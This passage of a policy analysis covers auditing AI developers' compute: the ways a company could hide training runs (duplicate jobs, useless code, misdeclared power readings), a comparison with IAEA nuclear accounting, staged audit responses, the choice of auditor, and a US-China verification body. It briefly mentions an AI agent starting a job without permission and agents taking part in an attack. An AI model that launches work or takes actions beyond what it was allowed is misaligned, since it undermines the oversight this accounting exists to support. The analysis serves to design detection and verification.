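A developer might also inflate its workloads on purpose. It could log the same job twice under different names, and both entries would pass a re-run. The auditor can search for near-duplicates and credit only the first, since an honest company would normally save the result and reuse it. The developer could also declare code with many calculations that don't affect the result, then skip them in the real run. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest trick to counter, and suggest having a compiler and an AI model search the code for useless steps. Or the developer could use a small model to predict a large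 model's answers instead of running it, which the auditor can expose by asking for the large model's intermediate results.

Power readings also leave room for a subtler way to underreport compute. Suppose the reading on one server fits either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and the reading on another fits either 200 of training or 100 of inference. If the developer declares the 100-unit option on both servers but secretly does the 200-unit option, it has declared only 100 of the 200 units it did of each kind of work. Baker and colleagues would reject such a declaration because an honest company would have given each server the work it does best.

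### How much could hide in the gap

At the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for, the example fleet would have 2 million unexplained chip-hours a fortnight, or 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A developer can spread a hidden run over several fortnights by saving the half-trained model and continuing to train it in the next one. The table shows how long a hidden run would take.

| Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Unexplained share | FLOP per fortnight | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
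|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| 100,000 | 1% | 4.8 × 10²³ | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 1 million | 6% | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| 1 million | 1% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 weeks | 9½ months |

A skilled cheater who used 8-bit numbers and reached 60% utilisation could cut the sixteen months in the first row to just over five.

A percentage target alone is therefore a poor standard for ruling out large training runs. A gap of 1% is almost harmless in the smaller fleet, but in the larger one it leaves room for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year. A limit on the unexplained FLOP over a fixed period would be better. For example, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP a year would allow the smaller fleet a gap of 0.8% and the larger one 0.08%. Keeping the gap to 0.08% requires far more precision than Dean and Larsen expect from an audit, so a company with a million chips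 might also have to accept physical restrictions, such as slow connections between groups of chips. A percentage does suit the example developer's promise, because that promise is about a share of the fleet.

A running total helps to catch small, steady diversions. Suppose random measurement errors typically move each fortnight's remainder up or down by 1% of the fleet. If the developer diverts 0.5%, nobody will notice it in a single report. Over a year of 26 reports, the errors mostly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.2% in the average, so the 0.5% becomes visible. However, a meter that always reads slightly wrong would produce the same pattern, so someone has to recalibrate the meters before anyone accuses the developer.

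These calculations can't determine how large a gap is acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar question that the United States and the Soviet Union faced in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

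### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA have closed similar books for decades. For each site and period, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. It also sets a time within which inspectors should detect a loss, traditionally one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon.

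Compute accounting could copy this combination of a quantity and a deadline. The significant quantity might be 10²⁵ FLOP, and the deadline should be shorter than the time the unexplained hours would take to produce it. For the example fleet with a 6% gap, that time is seven weeks. If each report appears a week after the fortnight it covers, the auditor may learn of a problem three weeks after it began, leaving four weeks to act. Fortnightly reports would be too slow for the fleet with a million chips.

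At large nuclear plants, too, a small percentage error can be a large amount of material. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on accounting alone at such plants, and also uses seals, cameras and inspections.

The parallel is weakest for the closing stock, the last term of the formula. In 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 70 kg of plutonium stuck in its equipment. The operator could dismantle and clean the equipment and weigh what came out. Chip-hours leave no such residue, so if the records for a fortnight are incomplete, searching the servers will not recover the missing hours. A hidden run does leave a trained model, but the developer can copy it to a few disks and take it away.

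The compute needed for a dangerous model also falls as developers find better algorithms, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is set by physics. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier for this reason and because chips are getting faster and more plentiful. The parties would have to keep lowering the significant quantity, and each reduction would make the audit harder.

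Compute is easier to control than plutonium in one respect. A state can quietly stockpile plutonium for decades, but it can't stockpile chip-hours. A hidden training run has to continue for weeks or months, and inspectors can catch it at any point during that time.

### Faults, mistakes and cheating

An unexplained chip-hour may result from a broken cable or a secret project, and an auditor can often tell which only by combining several kinds of evidence.

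| Discrepancy | Innocent cause | Dishonest cause | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log covers fewer hours than the chips had | Some servers lost contact with the log | Somebody ran jobs outside the scheduler | Power and network records for those servers |
| A re-run gives a different result | A hardware error or a missing setting | The chips did other work | A second re-run with the exact set-up |
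| A job has the wrong label | The rule is hard to apply | Staff want to stay under the limit | Whom the errors favour, and when the labels changed |
| The provider's bill shows more hours | The two records start at different times | The developer left out an account | Totals over several months |
| The accounts exceed 100% | Two systems logged the same job | The developer inflated its workloads | Near-duplicate jobs and useless code |

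Known error rates can help test the claim that random memory errors caused a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found upper rates of one and thirty such errors per billion device-hours. At the higher rate, the example fleet would have about one error every two weeks, or several if each AI chip contains several memory devices. If 10 of 300 randomly chosen jobs fail their re-runs, random memory errors are almost certainly not the reason.

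Wrong labels can be tested in a similar way. If reviewers make honest mistakes in both directions equally often, the chance that at least 11 out of 12 mistakes favour the developer is about 0.3%. Such a pattern is a good reason to ask further questions, but it doesn't prove fraud. For example, under a rule that counts any positive effect on capabilities, honest staff will probably overlook some effects, and those mistakes all favour the developer.

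The auditor then has to find out who was responsible. A customer may have misled its cloud provider, the two may have worked together, or an AI agent may have started the job without permission. In an audit between states, a company may have broken the rules with its government's help or against its orders. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them sooner than a foreign verifier. A prompt report would suggest that the company or customer was responsible, and a failure to report would give the auditor reason to suspect the provider or government. That suspicion is reasonable when a provider can see what is happening on its servers, but unfair when it rents out bare-metal servers and has no readings from inside the chips.

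### A staged response

Suppose the example fleet's unexplained hours rise from 1.3 million to 2 million in one fortnight. The extra 700,000 would be enough to run about 2,080 chips around the clock. Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings, which could work as follows in this case:

1. **Query.** The auditor asks for an explanation within three days. The developer replies that 260 servers, with eight chips each, lost contact with the log after a software update.
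2. **Wider sampling.** The auditor checks the power and network records of those servers, re-runs more of their jobs and interviews the engineers. Hours with good evidence move out of the unexplained share.
3. **Inspection.** If the evidence is still poor, inspectors visit the site, check serial numbers and look for extra cables. They may also ask to see code that is normally off limits. Baker and colleagues would first let more of the developer's own staff examine it, and outsiders only as a last resort.
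4. **Pause.** In an extreme case, the verifier demands that the developer switch off the suspect servers until the investigation ends.
5. **Partial penalty.** If the doubts remain, the developer pays some of the penalty for a proven violation.

Baker and colleagues cite a 1985 arms control study that recommended a permanent commission of experts to deal with ambiguities promptly, before either side made a public accusation.

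False alarms cost much more at the fourth stage than at the first, so the verifier should pause as few chips as possible. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, pausing the 2,080 suspect chips costs about $100,000 a day, while pausing the whole fleet costs $4.8 million a day and also loses customers.

The trigger for a query should also be lower than the trigger for an inspection. Suppose six companies report every fortnight, and the verifier sends a query whenever the gap exceeds its normal level by more than two standard deviations. If all six are honest, they would receive three or four queries a year between them. With a trigger of three standard deviations, they would receive one about every five years. But if a company hid work equal to two standard deviations, the higher trigger would reduce the chance of detecting it in a given report from 50% to 16%.

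Accepting excuses too easily does as much damage as raising false alarms. If the auditor accepts "logging failure" every time, a cheater can keep using that excuse. Partial penalties discourage repeated ambiguity. For the example promise, the simplest penalty is to count all unexplained hours as work on stronger models, perhaps after a small allowance for faults. The developer then has a good reason to repair its logging, and the auditor doesn't have to prove bad intent. A developer that refuses to answer should face a larger penalty than one that gives a poor explanation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

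### Who should audit

These decisions require judgment, so it matters who makes them. The table compares four possible auditors.

| | Company-hired auditors | California's designated verifiers | State inspectors | Joint US-China body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The company can choose and replace them | The company chooses, but the state can withdraw the designation | Independent of the company but not of the government | Neither government controls it alone |
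| Access | What the company grants | What the company grants | What the law compels | Agreed records, then inspections if there is a suspicion |
| Skill | Can recruit from the industry | The state has yet to set the criteria | Hard to hire at government salaries | Needs experts whom both sides accept |
| Pay | From the company | From the company, regardless of the result | From the taxpayer | From both governments |

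On 29 September 2026, six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The commitments are voluntary, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. On 3 December, company leaders and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor hired to monitor model safety might never look at how a company divides its chips, unless the contract requires it.

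California has gone further on independence. Its SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The company may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

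These laws leave two gaps for compute accounting. They don't require anyone to hire a verifier, and they cover audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of a purely voluntary promise might not qualify. It would be more likely to qualify if the company put its compute figures in the safety framework that California already requires, as Dean and Larsen propose.

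The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, objected that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for verifiers and doesn't require independent validation of their methods. This objection is serious for compute accounting because few of its methods have been tested against someone determined to cheat. The association also feared that voluntary audits would become an expectation, because courts may consider them when an AI system causes harm. That would be an advantage to anyone who wants more audits. OpenAI belongs to the association but supported both laws.

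Auditors can depend on the company they audit for more than their fee. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). An auditor of compute could afford to be more independent, since re-running 300 single steps of the example training run costs $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The larger obstacle is that the weights may not be allowed off the developer's premises.

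State inspectors don't need the company's permission or its money, and they can follow a discrepancy to a supplier or a bank. But a government that wants its companies to win a race may not investigate thoroughly. The example developer's rivals have a stronger interest in the truth. Companies that made the same promise could pay into a common fund and choose one another's auditors, while the state compels access. This seems the best arrangement within one country, because the developer doesn't choose its own auditor and the audit doesn't rely entirely on officials.

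### A joint body for the United States and China

Daley describes how a body for two rival states might work. The United States and China would agree that developers must declare any training run above a certain size in advance. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories and request supervised access if something looked wrong. The two countries would decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The agreement would give warning of large runs without capping them. Both countries would accept this more easily if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, but a country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to join.

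Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI want a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous advances. An undetected violation would matter more under that agreement than under Daley's, so the verifier would need the unexplained share to be much smaller.

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits but don't mention inspections. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written for the Safe AI Forum, explores possible next steps, including how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, how verification could work through oversight, proofs and infrastructure,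 and how the two countries could research methods that both trust. Shih and colleagues don't present a finished plan, and say that finding acceptable arrangements will take more testing and talks with authorities and industry.

Joint research is a sensible start because neither country has to give the other access to a working data centre. Engineers could reconcile the compute totals for a small test cluster, with one team hiding work and the other looking for it. Both countries would learn the error rates before having to agree on how large a discrepancy to accept.

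### Secrets, surveillance and power

Even a total alone can reveal valuable information, such as the start of a rival's large training run. Daley argues that this problem reinforces itself. More access gives the verifier more assurance but exposes more secrets, while limiting access leaves doubt that opponents of the agreement use to demand even more access. With better AI tools, the verifier can also extract more from the same records, including things it was never meant to learn.

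One reply is that the verifier can receive conclusions instead of data. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors combine their measurements into a statement such as "this model took less than X FLOP" without giving the exact number. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case for cryptographic proofs in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

This reply works well for routine reports but less well when the totals don't match. Each stage of an investigation exposes more of the developer's information, and Baker and colleagues concede that letting the verifier read the developer's code would breach confidentiality. A verifier that wanted secrets could keep disputing honest accounts to get them. The parties could limit the number of intrusive inspections each year, but they would have to agree on the number, which the nuclear test-ban negotiators failed to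 do in 1963.

Customers also have reason to object, because the records may include their conversations. Baker and colleagues would confine the system to large-scale computing, which leaves out home computers and small firms. They also suggest letting large customers keep their own records, exempting small customers, or deleting data within days if the accounts show no discrepancy. Quick deletion protects privacy but weakens the deterrent, since an auditor could no longer recheck the data months later with better tools. Keeping a small random sample for longer would be a fair compromise.

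The third worry is the power held by whoever reconciles the totals, who can accuse a company of cheating and, under some proposals, switch off its chips. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip could stop working unless it installs an update every few months, which would give great power to whoever controls the updates. They suggest that this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A quorum would restrain a single government, though a few powerful ones could still act together against everyone else. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The IAEA reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves the response to states. Compute accounting can easily separate reporting from enforcement in the same way, because an auditor can add up chip-hours without being able to switch off the chips.
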